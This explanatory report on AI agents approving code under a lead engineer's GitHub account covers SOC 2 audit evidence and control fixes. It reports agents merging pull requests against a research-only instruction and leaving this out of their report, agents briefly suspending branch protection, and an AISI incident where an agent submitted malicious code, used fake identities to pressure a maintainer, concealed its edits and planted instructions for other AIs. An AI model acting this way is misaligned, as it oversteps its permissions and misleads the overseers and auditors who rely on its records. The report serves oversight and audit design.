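Manji combined the two results to show whose approval each of the 263 October merges rested on:

| Valid approval from | Pull request opened by | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Lead account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with an agent marker | 57 |
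| Lead account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, without a marker | 14 |

The last two rows together cover 71 merges (27%) whose only valid approval came from an agent using the lead account. In 57 of them, an agent had also helped write the change, so GitHub showed one person checking another's work when agents had been involved in both writing and approving it.

Manji sometimes made the approval decision and left the agent to submit it, and at other times told the agent to review the change critically and decide. Nobody recorded which of these 71 approvals were which. The transcripts contain the agent's review and its command to approve, but they don't show whether Manji had read the code. The agent probably made the decision for some of the changes but not all of them, and nobody can now work out how many.

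The 192 merges approved from engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and surveyed both engineers instead. One reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, read the text that would go out and decided whether to approve. In this process a person makes the decision, but someone who checks only what an agent found may miss the problems it missed. Asked whether they read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

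The record of a human approval can omit its conditions. On 16 October one of the engineers approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead account merged both changes without the fix.

The study covers only three people at one company, and the rule applied without exceptions for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers, who may have softened their criticism. Claude helped to analyse the data and write the paper. Outsiders can't repeat the matching because the transcripts are confidential. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to other companies, but one documented case is enough to establish the central finding that a project can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge without anyone knowing who made the decisions.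 Manji also had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in the company's controls just before an audit.

### Actions that nobody asked for

An instruction can be as misleading as an approval. On 19 August, a research-only agent in Manji's setup was instructed to report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent's report didn't mention this, so Manji learned of it from a routine query. The transcript no longer exists, so this account comes from an incident record written that day.

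GitHub would have attributed those merges to the account the agent was using. A saved prompt would have shown that the agent had acted against its instructions and that nobody had asked for the merges. A reader could wrongly infer from the prompt alone that the agent had only done research, or from the merges alone that somebody had asked for them.

Manji's team wrote standing corrections for later sessions after incidents like this. Of the 45 written between 21 September and 8 October, technical barriers fully enforced 3 and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text and relied on an agent reading and following them.

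The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered a much more serious case in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could solve a cyber-security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, and AISI had deliberately switched off filters that normally block dangerous uses. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

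AISI found no resulting harm and warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, and some of the runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent believed the people it approached were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

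One agent could appear in a public discussion as several independent supporters of its own code, so a reader who counted the accounts would have overestimated how many people had looked at the change. AISI describes the fake accounts as pressuring the maintainer, not approving the code, so the outcome still depended on a person with the authority to refuse. An AI reviewer wouldn't necessarily have been safer in that role, because the Mythos 5 agent also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems.

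### What a SOC 2 auditor would see

Bashi AI tightened its review rule partly because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their financial documents. It was preparing for an audit under SOC 2, a US standard under which an independent accountant reports on a service provider's controls. Customers use the report to judge whether to trust the provider with their data.

The audit uses the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1, which covers software changes, calls for an organisation to authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps. The accompanying guidance suggests one process for authorising a change before development begins and another for approving it before it goes into use. These correspond roughly to instructing an agent and accepting its work.

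CC8.1 doesn't require a second person to read the code. Each organisation chooses its own controls, and Bashi AI chose approval by an account other than the author's. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that a 2022 revision left the criteria unchanged and that an organisation doesn't have to follow every point of the guidance. Separation of duties still matters to auditors. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, calls it critical that nobody can approve or test their own work.

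GitHub's records answer an auditor's usual questions only in part:

| Question | What GitHub records | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, the time and the commit | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did the approval cover the merged version? | The approved commit and the branch's final commit | How closely anyone read a large combined change |
| Did the tests pass first? | The test run's result and times | What the tests included at that time |
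| Did anything bypass the rule? | The current protection settings | Earlier settings |
| Who merged the change? | The account and the time | Whether an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the earlier settings from session transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write. The change log was wrong at least once. On 1 October, a script misread the test results of four changes and merged them, and the log recorded all four as passing.

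Manji expects an auditor to focus on changes that reached customers. By the end of the study, these included 43 of the 71 merges that relied on an agent's approval. On GitHub, the auditor would see 43 approvals by the technical lead, each for the right commit and made before the merge, and would find no reason to question them. The auditor might ask more about the 17 merges into protected branches that broke the rule between 28 September and 2 October. Thirteen of these were approved afterwards and four were never approved. The four are the more serious finding, because an emergency procedure can allow late approval.

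No auditor has yet assessed any of this. Manji proposes to disclose the agents' approvals in the system description, the part of a SOC 2 report where a company explains its service and controls. That seems the least a company should do, because a customer told only that a second engineer approves each change would get the wrong impression. EY notes that, under the revised guidance, the description should include enough detail to give readers a reasonable understanding of the controls. Disclosure wouldn't repair the old records, though, and Manji thinks a person with authority should also have to take responsibility for each decision.

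According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, a proposed replacement for the criteria would apply to audits that begin on or after 31 December 2027 if the AICPA adopts it.

### Separate accounts and human approvers

Giving agents their own accounts would make records like Bashi AI's more accurate, because GitHub would show an agent as the approver. But the agent could still provide the required second approval, because the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews.

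Manji therefore suggests combining separate accounts with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for particular parts of a project. If the file names only people and the project requires a code owner's approval, agents can still review and comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Agents could keep permission to write and merge code, but only people could change the protection settings. That restriction would also have prevented the agents from suspending the rule for ten seconds in September.

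The arrangement fails if an agent can use a code owner's login, so a company would have to keep that login where agents can't run commands, such as on a separate device.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says the person who asks Copilot for a change can't provide a required approval for it, so another reviewer has to. This rule stops one person from both requesting and approving a change, as does GitLab's practice of attributing an agent's merge request to the person who prompted it. But the rule wouldn't have affected Bashi AI's 71 merges, even if it had applied to every agent, because one of the engineers had opened each pull request and the lead account had approved it. The requester and the approver already appeared to be different people.

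The second reviewer can now also be a program. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's review tool submit approvals that count towards a project's requirement (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the tool to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, and the announcement about approvals makes no exception for them. Maya might therefore ask Copilot for a fix, find that her own approval doesn't count, and merge the fix on Copilot's approval.

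A company might reasonably accept Copilot's approval for a spelling correction in a manual. The record would at least be accurate, since it would name Copilot as the approver. An auditor could then decide whether the company's controls allowed it, which wasn't possible with approvals under the lead's name.

GitHub can also require approval of the final version from someone other than the last person to push. The lead account made the last push on some of the 71 pull requests, when a script brought their branches up to date. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub's rule counts such an update as a push, so it's unclear how many of the 71 approvals the rule would have blocked.

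### Decision records that agents can't write

Records of decisions are useful as evidence only if the agent can't create them. An agent could add "approved on Tom's instruction" to a review, or include its session identifier, but either would be the agent's claim. An approval that Tom submits from an account no agent can use would be much better evidence that he made the decision.

It still wouldn't show what he had read. Manji recommends that teams define what a person's approval means. For one engineer at Bashi AI, it meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. GitHub doesn't enforce conditions written in the text of an approval, so teams should also put them in a request for changes, which can block a merge.

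Requiring people to submit every approval would take time and might encourage them to approve changes without reading them. At Bashi AI, the lead would have had to submit about 32 more approvals a week. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day, and a company working at that rate could hardly ask a person to study each one. Chung and Hassan suggest merging low-risk, well-tested changes automatically and keeping human approval for riskier ones. This would probably produce more careful decisions than a rule that nominally requires a person to approve every change, as long as the records clearly identify which changes no person approved.

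Manji has not yet tested the separate accounts, the code-owner rule or the last-push rule. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the auditor tested the company's controls.
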